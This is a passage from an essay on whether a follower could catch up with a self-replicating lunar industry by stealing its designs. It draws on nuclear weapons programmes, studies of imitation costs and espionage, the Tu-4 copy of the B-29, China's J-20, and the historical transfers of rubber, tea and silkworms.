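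MacKenzie and Spinardi set out the evidence in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, beginning with how badly the physicists at Los Alamos underestimated their task. By early 1943 the physicists understood the idea of the bomb well enough to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, had thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, and much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

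MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that these did not replace judgement. A new designer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put the craft into a classified textbook and found it impossible. If a part had a nick or a scratch, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

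The designers had a motive for saying this. Many were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case if computers could not replace experience. But the minority who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge was important.

The most relevant evidence for a follower is how nuclear weapons spread. MacKenzie's dates for the first five countries to build them are below. The Soviet dates start in 1945 and leave out the programme's small wartime beginnings.

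| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | stolen American plans |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | apparently none with the design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little on the design |

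When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet atomic bomb design work, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, although the stolen plans gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

Britain had plans for the atomic bomb and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They helped to write a manual from memory, meant to save Britain from repeating the American work. They could list the components clearly but often didn't know how to make them. The first plan for a British atomic research centre allowed for fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The team also gave up on making an exact copy and changed the design.

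These dates fit the thesis but don't prove it. Every country in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can separate the time this took from the time spent on design. Britain had scientists from the original team and still took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. But Britain also had less money and gave the work lower priority, and these factors seem to have mattered at least as much as contact with Los Alamos.

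Livermore's case avoids this difficulty because the laboratory could use the American stock of nuclear material. It opened in September 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents, but few of its staff had ever designed a weapon, and the two laboratories got on badly. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first was so weak that it left the device's tower standing. A third test, in April 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

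Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures are poor evidence about how a faithful copy would have gone, though people often cite them as proof that documents are not enough. They are better evidence of what happens when a team uses the documents for one design to attempt a very different one, as a follower would if it stole plans in order to leapfrog.

Pakistan seems closer to a true test of copying. American officials have said that China gave it the complete design of a bomb that had already worked. According to MacKenzie's sources, Pakistan still took several years to master the design, and one official said that having a recipe does not mean the first cake will be a success. Dennis thinks the gift had minimal effect on Pakistan's speed, and also mentions reports that China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. All of this rests on press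 reports and mostly unnamed officials. Nobody outside the programme knows how long Pakistan would have taken without the design, so it is hard to say how much time the design saved.

Some evidence counts against the thesis that missing skills are hard to replace. The first tests of the overseas programmes that MacKenzie examined all seem to have worked. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had. Missing skill therefore seems to delay the first working system more than later ones.

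### A delay, not a barrier

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", not a show stopper. A programme without it fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, but a country with enough money and determination will probably succeed, as the Soviet Union did.

The delay can last weeks or years. In Iran's uranium enrichment programme, engineers had all the materials and plenty of information, but many of their machines broke and they could not see why. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that the cause was a small habit of the technicians who assembled the machines. The engineers found it by trial and error, and it probably delayed the programme by weeks. The delay with the laser electrodes was about six months. The sapphire measurement took nearly twenty years, but it was a minor problem for a few university groups, and some Western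 scientists doubted that the Russian results were right.

Such doubts can delay a follower as much as missing skill does. A physicist told Collins that people would never believe a helium–neon laser could work unless they already knew it, because starting one takes so much patience. MacKenzie makes a similar point about the atomic bomb. After Hiroshima every government knew that a bomb could be built, and after the British test of 1952 French sceptics found it harder to argue that only a superpower could build one. Anyone who watched a leader's factory double on the Moon would learn that replicators can work, without having to steal any files.

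Stolen project records would add to a follower's confidence. Collins suggested that scientists should publish how many attempts a result took, so that others would know how long to keep trying. Few do, but an engineering programme's schedules and test logs contain that number. A follower that knew the leader had needed 200 attempts to get a furnace working would not give up after 50.

People can also build a skill into a machine. Dennis recalls that in the early days of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a piece of DNA, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, which laboratories now buy and train their staff to use. Factories can now buy particle accelerators in the same way, so they no longer have to hire people from Berkeley to get one.

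A follower could buy computer-controlled machine tools and industrial robots, which already do work that once needed a skilled machinist or welder. The skills it still lacked would mostly be in processes that nobody sells yet, such as making usable alloys from lunar soil or getting robots to repair one another.

Good equipment has not been enough for countries that lacked people with the skills to use it. Iraq began work on a nuclear bomb in the mid-1970s and bought much of what it needed from Western companies. It also had relevant computer programs, but it still had no bomb in 1991. An Israeli air raid had put its reactor out of action in 1981, but MacKenzie also blames a shortage of skilled staff. Libya reportedly arranged to buy a complete weapons programme from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have run it.

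### What a stolen file would hold

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, by Ritchie (2023), treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills and institutions, all of which a country would have to dismantle to disarm for good. A follower copying a self-replicating industry would have to build a system like that, with thousands of processes, many of which use the products of the others. The follower would need part designs, process recipes, the start-up order and a way to find faults, and a stolen file would help much more with some of these than with others.

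The file would contain almost all of the part designs, because shapes, materials and tolerances are explicit knowledge and a computer-run factory must already have them in digital form. It would mainly lack information about which tolerances matter. Without that, the follower has to make everything as exactly as the drawings specify, like the laboratory that struggled with its electrodes, or find out by experiment where something as crude as banister rail will do. The drawings also don't show what to do with a scratched part. The designs of vitamin parts might be missing altogether, since a leader that buys its chips needs only a catalogue number.

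The stolen designs would also include process recipes, with temperatures, times and machine settings, but these would be harder to transfer. One of the weapons engineers MacKenzie quotes complained that batches of material are never quite the same and that equivalent materials are never exactly equivalent. A recipe for lunar soil would be tuned to the soil at the leader's site, and a follower would probably land somewhere else. Years of sensor readings would help by showing how the leader had adjusted the settings when the soil changed.

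The order of start-up is a harder problem. A file copied from a mature replicator would contain instructions for building the next factory using a working one, which the follower does not have. The follower needs the history of the first seed, including which machine ran first, what it ran on before the refinery was ready and which parts came from Earth in the meantime. The leader's archives may contain all this, but perhaps in old plans that the engineers abandoned halfway through. Even with this history, the follower would have to change the start-up order to suit its own equipment.

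A stolen file would help least with fault-finding. Logs of past breakdowns would be useful, but they cover the leader's faults, and a follower with different suppliers, soil and staff would have some of its own. Some faults might also appear only after several generations. If each set of machine tools is slightly less accurate than the set that made it, the first few copies could work well and the fifth might not. A leader would discover this by running five generations, and a follower that stole the plans before then would have to do the same.

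Suppose, for illustration, that the file covers 1,000 processes and that the description of each has a 1% chance of missing something essential. The chance that everything works first time is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the copy will almost certainly fail at first. But the expected number of gaps is only 10. If engineers fix them one after another at three weeks each, the delay is 30 weeks, during which a leader that doubles every year grows about 1.5-fold. If the chance is 10% per process, there are about 100 gaps and the delay is almost six years, during which the leader grows about 54-fold.

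Several teams working at once could shorten this, but not in proportion to the number of teams, because while the refinery is producing bad metal, nobody can tell whether the workshops that use it have faults of their own.

How much of this know-how a thief could take depends on how the leader runs its factory. The bomb programmes could leave a great deal to the judgement of machinists and designers because those people were always at hand. A replicator that works without people must have its instructions built in, and software, perhaps including AI, must do the work of skilled people. The better it runs unattended, the more of the leader's know-how must exist in a form that can be copied. In the scheme proposed by Metzger and colleagues, however, people on Earth at first operate the lunar robots by remote control, so a thief who took every file would still lack the operators.

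## How much time and money has copying saved?

The best measurements of the cost of copying come from ordinary business, because companies often copy one another's products and record what they spend. In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They asked firms how much it cost to imitate each product legally and how long it took. The cost included research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research until its version went on sale. On average, the imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long, as Mansfield reported in *R&D and Innovation* (1984).

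Individual products varied widely around these averages. The cost ratio was below 40% or above 90% in about half the cases. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, usually because the innovator knew far more about the field than its rivals did. Mansfield found that much of the variation depended on the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, presumably because an imitator can skip some of the research but still has to build a plant. A follower in space would likewise save on design but pay in full for its own hardware and launches.

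Small differences in the time ratio matter greatly when the leader is growing exponentially. If a follower had to repeat a leader's fifteen years of development while the leader's industry doubled every year, the leader's industry would end up almost 33,000 times larger than the follower's. If the follower took 70% as long, the leader's industry would be about 1,450 times larger, and if it took 40% as long, 64 times larger.

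Mansfield's imitators were established firms in the same industry, with their own laboratories and factories, so a newcomer would probably have done worse. On the other hand, the imitators stayed within the law. Patents were usually a small obstacle, raising the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of the 33 patented or patentable products, but the imitators also had to work without the innovator's private files.

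### What firms rely on to stay ahead

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business how well various methods protected a new process or product. The managers scored each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Their average scores are below.

| Method | New processes | New products |
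|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Learning from production faster than rivals | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Secrecy protects processes better than products because a firm has to sell its products, and rivals can then take them apart. The managers thought they learned more about products than about processes from reverse engineering. A leader in self-replicating industry could keep all its machines and sell only metal or electricity, which would reveal very little about how the machines worked.

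These are opinions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed, but their estimates of the cost of copying are close to Mansfield's. In 104 of 127 lines of business, the typical answer was that copying a major new unpatented process would cost a rival between 51% and 100% of what the innovator had spent on research and development. In 84 of 129 lines, the typical estimate of the time needed was one to three years. The managers most often thought that only three to five firms could copy such a process at all. They considered guided missiles among the products that were very expensive to copy even though patents did little to protect them. Levin and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the product.

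### What espionage was worth

East Germany provides the best evidence on theft. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, its secret police, kept an electronic index of the material its informants sent from the West, and archivists decoded it in the 1990s. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the keywords in this index to assign each item from 1970 to 1989 to an industry. They then tested whether the industries that received more stolen information later closed more of their gap with West Germany in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital.

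Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items, and it was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. The stolen information also seems to have crowded out East Germany's own research, so copying may have left its industries less able to invent for themselves.

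The spying was cheap for what it achieved. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020), a Washington think tank's summary of an earlier version of the study, gives a return of more than 500 to 1. That figure includes the cost of the spying but not of the factories that used the results. The summary also puts the productivity gain in electronics at 41%.

But West Germany was still 3.6 times as productive as East Germany at the end, according to ITIF. If the 13.3% estimate is right, the ratio without espionage would have been about 4.2. In 1988 East Germany presented a one-megabit memory chip, which Japanese companies had been selling for about two years, and it never managed to mass-produce it.

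The Soviet Union ran a larger operation. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) cites a 1985 CIA assessment, based on secret Soviet documents, that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology. The CIA judged that this saved up to two years on projects at an advanced stage and up to five years on those at an early stage. It published these figures while the American government was pressing for tighter export controls, so they may be too high. If the leader's industry doubled every year, a follower that saved two years would cut the leader's size advantage by a factor of 4, and one that saved five years would cut it by a factor of 32.

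### A bomber copied part by part

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan and Manchuria. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned them. The B-29 had pressurised cabins and remote-controlled gun turrets that the crew aimed with the help of computers. The Soviet Union had no comparable aircraft, and the United States had refused to supply any B-29s. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber within two years.

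Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, used another for flight training and kept the third intact for reference. They measured, weighed and photographed about 105,000 parts, and sent samples to research institutes to identify the materials. Stalin had forbidden changes, so any departure from the original needed high-level permission. This rule was crude but sensible, because the engineers didn't know which details mattered.

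The first difficulty was the thickness of the metal. Boeing had used sheet sized in fractions of an inch, such as one sixteenth (1.5875 millimetres), which no Soviet mill produced. Slightly thicker sheet would make the aircraft too heavy and slightly thinner sheet would make it too weak, so the engineers had to recalculate the strength of the structure and choose among metric sheets from 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres thick. The finished copy, the Tu-4, weighed only about 1% more than the original when empty.

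Suppliers were a bigger problem because Soviet industry did not make many of the alloys, plastics, instruments and electronic devices in the B-29. About 900 factories and institutes had to learn how. Tupolev used existing Soviet equipment where it was good enough, including cannon and engines. The engines came from a Soviet design bureau that had been developing engines from a licence-built American model since the 1930s.

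The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. The B-29 had first flown about 25 months after Boeing's contract for the first prototypes. Testing of the Tu-4 then lasted until 1949, partly because of trouble with the engines and propellers, whereas the B-29 had gone into combat 21 months after its first flight. By these measures, copying saved hardly any time. A fairer comparison is with the four-engined bomber that Tupolev had been working on himself, which depended on equipment that Soviet factories couldn't make. Nobody knows how long that bomber would have taken, but it would probably have been several years longer.

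By the time the Soviet Union had built most of its roughly 850 Tu-4s, jets had made them obsolete. Over Korea in 1951, Soviet-built jet fighters shot down so many B-29s that the Americans stopped flying them by day. The new suppliers were worth more than the bomber because they could now make the materials and electronics for Tupolev's own jet bomber, the Tu-16, which first flew in 1952.

A follower that copied a seed factory might also end up with an outdated machine, but this would hurt it less than it hurts an air force, whose obsolete bombers get shot down. An obsolete replicator still doubles, only more slowly, and can help build its successor.

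### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying was easier in the era of the Tu-4. They think weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much, even with the help of hacking and world trade. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Each extra component can interfere with the others, and tolerances have shrunk. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. A copier therefore now needs much more specialised skill and equipment, and more of the leader's knowledge is tacit and spread among thousands of people.

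Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers, one of which is imperial Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made every other battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had delayed research on turbines. But German companies were making modern turbines by 1910–11, and Krupp's six-inch armour was about as good as eight-inch British plate. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany caught up in three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

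China had far more help when it set out to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, bought Russian engines to study, and recruited foreign engineers. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, still entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the programme started, and the F-22 had taken roughly as long. Gilli and Gilli considered the J-20 clearly inferior, with underpowered engines and a shape that radar could detect too easily from the side and rear. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and in that last year one of the new engines exploded on a test stand.

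Copying did not save much money on the J-20 either. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They call this a saving of 14% to 20%, but the figures give 16% to 30%. That would not be unusual among Mansfield's products, half of which had savings between 10% and 60%, although Mansfield's ratio covers development as well as production.

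Gilli and Gilli also point out that the original maker can struggle to make something again. The United States forgot how to produce a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, and needed ten years and more than $90 million to relearn it. Six years after F-22 production ended, the air force found that restarting it would cost about $10 billion.

The comparison between Germany and China has several weaknesses. It rests on one ship and one aircraft, and the F-22 may be about the hardest thing to copy. Germany also designed its own ships once it knew that the idea behind the *Dreadnought* worked, rather than copying British plans, and it already had some of the world's best steelmakers. The German case is therefore better evidence of how fast a strong industrial country could match a rival than of how much it gained by imitating one. Gilli and Gilli later wrote that their argument applied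 especially to ships and aircraft built to operate against capable opponents.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal, and Gilli and Gilli replied (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2019). Gilli and Gilli had criticised Horowitz, among others, for thinking that specific technologies are easy to copy. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the main obstacles are the money a new technology requires and how far an armed force has to reorganise itself to use it. If he is right, a country can have the hardware and still gain little from it, though this matters less for a replicator, which has to grow but does not have to fight.

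In a 2019 interview with Gady of *The Diplomat*, Mauro Gilli said the objection they heard most often was that a country with enough political will can find a way. He answered that some skills take decades to acquire however much a government wants them, and gave China's engines as an example. Gady also suggested that China could get around the problem with cheap missiles that threaten expensive American ships. Gilli partly agreed, but noted that China was also building its own aircraft carriers and fighters, which it would probably not do if missiles were enough.

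### What China has built since

Their evidence ended in 2018–19, and China has caught up a lot since then. Between about 2019 and 2021 it replaced the Russian engines in newly built J-20s with a Chinese one, the WS-10C. The more powerful engine China always intended for the J-20, the WS-15, was in flight tests by 2023, though outsiders can't easily tell how many aircraft in service have it. By 2025 most outside estimates put the number of J-20s above 200, while the United States had built 187 F-22s for service. In September 2025 China released film of a second stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off by catapult from its newest aircraft carrier. Two large tailless aircraft, which Western analysts generally take to be next-generation prototypes, had been flying since December 2024.

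China has therefore caught up further than readers of the article would have expected, and there are now more J-20s than F-22s. Whether a J-20 would beat an F-22 is unknown, because the two have never fought. But Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and for engines this has held up well. China began work on the WS-10 in the 1980s and took more than thirty years to produce a reliable engine for its best fighter, despite the hacking and the Russian engines it bought to study.

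A replicator's faults would be hard to trace, like those of a modern fighter such as the J-20. But it would be more like a battleship in that most of its machines would not have to perform at the limit of what is possible. The overweight machines in Metzger and colleagues' scheme can still dig and smelt, and they don't have to survive combat. The exceptions are vitamin parts such as chips, which demand more precision than any fighter. A follower that could buy its chips would face a problem closer to Germany's in 1906 than a follower that had to make them would.

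### What a follower must already have

A follower can gain little from knowledge it isn't ready to use, as China found with the British Spey jet engine. According to Cheung and colleagues, China took nearly three decades to learn to make its own version, longer than Western and Russian companies take to develop a new generation of engine. In 1975 a state factory in Xian signed a contract with the manufacturer, Rolls-Royce. The factory bought lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. But it agreed to build only ten engines, six of them from British kits, because its managers thought they could take a few samples apart and copy them.

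Rolls-Royce sent advisers, but the factory would not let them in, and its engineers went to the advisers' hotels to ask questions. The advisers said the only way to master the engine was to produce it in quantity. After twenty years of little progress, the factory changed its approach and in 1996 set up a joint venture with Rolls-Royce to make parts for civilian engines. China certified its version of the Spey in 2003 and began mass production in the late 2000s, when the design was about forty years old.

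The factory lacked absorptive capacity. Cheung and colleagues divide this into potential capacity, the ability to obtain and understand outside knowledge, and realised capacity, the ability to combine that knowledge with what one already knows and turn it into a working product. China had a good deal of potential capacity but little realised capacity. It had long had a large organisation for collecting and translating foreign research, which by 2006 employed about 50,000 people in some 400 centres. But the break with the Soviet Union in 1960 had cut short the training of many of its jet engine specialists, and its engine-makers had little money. One earlier jet engine had received 150 million yuan over twenty years, about 5% of what a comparable Western programme would have spent.

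A follower can sometimes buy the capacity it lacks. During the Cold War, an American spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Gilli and Gilli note that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union secretly bought better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and controls for them from Kongsberg of Norway, in breach of Western export rules. A leader that wanted to protect its designs would therefore have to monitor the trade in machine tools as well as secure its own files.

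A follower with a stolen replicator design would need machine tools, chips and launches. It would also need engineers who had already brought a complicated plant into production, because they would have to work out why the copy failed. The country with the best spies may not have the most relevant industry. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so it would start with plenty of equipment and many people who know how to run automated factories.

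A follower could build most of this capacity before the leader had succeeded and without stealing anything. It could run a nearly closed factory in a desert, feed it imitation lunar soil, and learn which machines break and which parts the factory can't make. If it then obtained the leader's plans, its engineers would know what to look for. A follower that started only after the leader's industry was already growing would have to do this work first, while that industry kept doubling.

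## What has happened when the thing copied could reproduce itself?

Living things are the only replicators anyone has ever stolen, so they are the closest historical test of what a follower could do with a captured seed factory. A rubber seed needs only suitable ground to grow into a tree that drops more seeds, whereas Tupolev had three complete American bombers and still needed about 900 factories and institutes to make more. In the two best-documented cases, rubber and tea, British growers in Asia overtook the original producer, but took about forty years each time.

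### Rubber

For most of the nineteenth century, rubber came mainly from wild trees in the Amazon forest. Frank and Musacchio's *The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930* puts Brazil's share of world sales at almost 90%. Lock's *The Trade In Wild Rubber* puts Pará rubber, the main Brazilian kind, at only about half of world supply, perhaps because Lock was thinking of later years, when Africa also exported a lot.

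The British government wanted its own supply of rubber. Kew Gardens in London asked Henry Wickham, an Englishman whose plantations had failed, to collect seeds of the Pará rubber tree for £10 per 1,000, according to European Rubber Journal's *ERJ archives 1982* (2015). In 1876 he collected 70,000 and chartered a steamship to carry them.

It is doubtful whether this was theft. Frank and Musacchio write that Brazil tried to keep the seeds in the country and that Wickham smuggled them out. But Brazilian law did not forbid the export, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Bio-Pirate! Henry Wickham’s Audacious Brazilian Rubber Removal* (2013), and European Rubber Journal reports that customs officials gave him priority clearance. He may have misled them by describing his cargo as delicate botanical specimens for the Queen's own gardens, which was true but incomplete.

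Rubber seeds die within weeks, and only about 2,700 of the 70,000 sprouted. *Analysis of Genetic Diversity and Resistance to Foliar Pathogens* reports that 90% of the 1,919 seedlings Kew sent to Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) survived, as did 22 sent to Singapore after all 50 in the first shipment there died. The whole operation cost about £1,505, according to *Selected Papers from the Kew Bulletin* (Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, 1906). Kew also received young trees from a second collector, Robert Cross, but could save only about 3% of them.

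The industry then grew as follows.

| Year | Progress in Asia |
|---|---|
| 1876 | The first seedlings reach Ceylon |
| 1881 | Trees in Ceylon flower and give 36 seeds |
| 1887 | Ceylon has its first large seed crop |
| 1895 | Commercial planting begins in Malaya |
| 1898 | Private estates in Ceylon cover about 750 acres |
| 1901 | Plantations across Asia cover 15,000 acres |
| 1907 | Plantations across Asia cover 433,000 acres |
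| About 1913 | Asian plantations export more rubber than Brazil |

Lack of demand held back rubber planting more than lack of seed did. Frank and Musacchio argue that wild trees could meet demand until the car industry took off, and investors saw little reason to wait six to eight years for a new plantation to yield. Seed was also a constraint. The growers spent the first eleven years mostly waiting for the trees to breed, and seed was still fairly scarce in 1898, when Ceylon's botanic gardens produced about 100,000 a year and a 300-acre estate needed 160,000.

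Once they did, the planted area grew 29-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Output followed, tripling in the Federated Malay States from about 130 tons of rubber in 1905 to about 390 tons in 1906, according to Museum Volunteers JMM's *W is for Wickham* (2022).

Brazil's exports of Pará rubber grew far more slowly. By Lock's figures, they rose from 6,601 tons in 1870 to 38,200 tons in 1910, doubling every 16 years. Brazil had the same tree and far more seed, but hardly anyone there planted it. A British consul reported in 1898 that people in the Amazon thought planting a waste of money while the forest showed no sign of running out. The planters in Asia therefore overtook a leader that made little use of its trees' ability to reproduce. A follower in space could not count on that, since the leader's industry would be doubling too.

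### What the planters had to learn

Growers who had rubber seeds still had to learn how to run a plantation. The first advice came from people who had seen the tree in Brazil, and some of it suited Asia badly, according to the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew. Cross had found rubber trees in swampy forest and explained how to plant cuttings on flooded land, but elsewhere floods killed them. The consul wrote that the tree grew poorly on cleared ground without the shade of other trees. Growers in Perak, in Malaya, meanwhile found that it did well almost anywhere, from swamps to the waste heaps of old mines.

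Getting the rubber out was harder. Henry Trimen, who ran the botanic gardens in Ceylon, first tapped five trees in 1882, when they were six years old. They gave so little that he waited another six years before trying again. In Perak, Dyak workers who knew how to tap other species cut into some Pará trees and gave up when the latex did not run at once. People then believed the trees contained no rubber, until a local curator collected more than a hundredweight (51 kilograms) from them.

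Even the spacing of the trees affected a plantation's returns. The oldest trees in Ceylon stood about 30 feet apart, and the gardens estimated in 1898 that such a plantation would yield about 90 pounds of rubber an acre in its twentieth year, too little to interest a private planter. Younger trees 12 feet apart gave slightly more per acre from only six tappings. The gardens calculated that a plantation with closer spacing could return about 27% a year on its cost.

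The Asian planters learned a better way to tap rubber trees than the one used in Brazil. Brazilian tappers struck the trunk with a small axe, often cutting into the wood, and years of this could kill a tree. From 1888 Henry Ridley, the director of Singapore's botanic garden, experimented with shallower cuts that let a tree yield for much longer. The Asian plantations also had cheaper labour, much of it from Indian workers, whom the planters often exploited. Frank and Musacchio cite estimates that a plantation needed about £210 of investment per tapper, compared with £337 in Brazil, and that its tappers could be up to 80% more productive.

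The seeds had also left behind a serious disease, South American leaf blight, a fungus that strips rubber trees of their young leaves. It does little harm to wild trees scattered through a forest, but it spreads quickly where they stand close together. Hora Júnior, Macedo and colleagues (2014), in *Erasing the Past*, blame it for the failure of plantations in tropical America in the early twentieth century, including Fordlandia, the American carmaker Henry Ford's huge estate in the Amazon. Because of the blight, Brazil could not simply copy the plantations back. South-East Asia has stayed free of the fungus, with the help of strict quarantine. *Assembly and Analysis of Differential Transcriptome Responses of Hevea brasiliensis* puts Latin America's share of the world's natural rubber at 3%, against 92% for Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia together.

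Asia could still lose most of its rubber trees to disease, because most of them descend from the few thousand seedlings of 1876 and a fungus that can kill one can probably kill most of the others. A follower that multiplied a single captured factory would have a similar problem, because every copy would have the same design faults and the follower might not know how to correct them.

### Tea

In the early nineteenth century Britain bought nearly all its tea from China. The East India Company, which ruled much of India, lost its monopoly on the China trade in 1833 and began looking for a way to grow its own tea. It brought in Chinese plants in 1836. In 1848 it sent Robert Fortune, a Scottish plant collector, to China to obtain the finest varieties of the plant, as he wrote in *A Journey to the Tea Countries of China*.

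Fortune shaved his head except for a pigtail, put on Chinese clothes and travelled through districts closed to foreigners. *The history of tea* (Butterworth, 2015) says he sent 20,000 plants to India on four ships in case one sank. *The great tea robbery*, in the South China Morning Post, reports 13,000 plants and 10,000 seeds, which may cover only part of the journey. Fortune used Wardian cases, sealed glass boxes that keep plants moist at sea, as Kew later did for its rubber seedlings.

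Making good tea took skill as well as plants. The first few chests of tea from Assam, in north-east India, reached London in 1839, but nobody in India yet knew how to process the leaves well. Fortune found that green and black tea come from the same plant, and that black tea gets its colour because the leaves oxidise before they are dried. Many Europeans had thought the two teas came from different plants. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Great British Tea Heist* explains that picking also takes skill, since one leaf from too far down the stem makes the tea harsh. Fortune therefore hired eight experienced Chinese tea-makers and took them to India with their tools.

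Most of Fortune's plants died, and those that lived made a lighter tea than the British liked. A variety that suited them better already grew in India, where the Singpho people of Assam had long cultivated it. An Assamese nobleman, Maniram Datta Barua, told a Scottish officer about it in the 1820s, and in December 1834 the botanist Nathaniel Wallich confirmed that it was tea. The Assam plant soon became much more important than anything Fortune had brought back.

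Chinese plants did contribute to the tea grown in Darjeeling, in the Himalayan foothills. Meegahakumbura, Wambulwa and colleagues (2018), in *Domestication Origin and Breeding History of the Tea Plant (Camellia sinensis)*, compared the DNA of 402 tea plants and their wild relatives from China and India. All the commercial varieties they sampled from Darjeeling were crosses between Chinese and Assam tea, and the Chinese parent may have supplied their resistance to cold. The DNA does not show whether that parent came with Fortune or with an earlier shipment.

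Fortune's tea-makers, and what he had learned about processing, may therefore have been worth more than his plants. Planters could use the Chinese method on Assam leaves, and from the 1870s they replaced much of the hand-rolling with machines. Similarly, a follower that already had a replicator that worked badly might gain more from the leader's processes than from the leader's machines.

India's tea industry still took decades to grow. By the usual figures, China supplied about 90% of Britain's tea in 1870 and about 10% in 1900. India passed China in about 1888, forty years after Fortune set out. Butterworth says that India supplied 90% of the British market by 1890, but that date is probably about ten years too early, and the figure may include Ceylon.

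### Silkworms

The oldest well-known theft of this kind, that of silkworms by the Byzantine Empire, is also the least certain. The empire had silk weavers but bought its raw silk from the East, mostly through its enemy Persia. Procopius, a historian of the time, wrote that in about 552 some monks offered to end this dependence for the emperor Justinian, then brought silkworm eggs from a distant country, hatched them and fed the caterpillars on mulberry leaves. Theophanes of Byzantium, who wrote a few decades later, credited a Persian who hid the eggs in a hollow cane. Theophanes's book survives only in a ninth-century summary, and neither version explains how the eggs survived a journey of many months without hatching.

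Byzantium learned to raise silkworms, however they arrived. Its weavers already knew how to weave silk, so it had less to learn than the rubber planters did. But it still wanted foreign silk. When Turkish envoys came to Constantinople in 568 to offer a trade that would bypass Persia, the emperor Justin II accepted.

### Von Neumann's constructor and its description

Von Neumann's account of self-replication explains why a thief can do more with a seed than with a bomber. He split the replicator into three machines and a description:

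- A, a constructor, builds whatever machine a description specifies.
- B, a copier, duplicates a description without acting on it.
- C, a controller, runs A, then B, and puts the new description into the new machine.

Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. If the description is φ(A + B + C), the constructor builds a second A + B + C, the copier duplicates φ(A + B + C), and the controller puts the two together. The result is a complete replicator with its own instructions:

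(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

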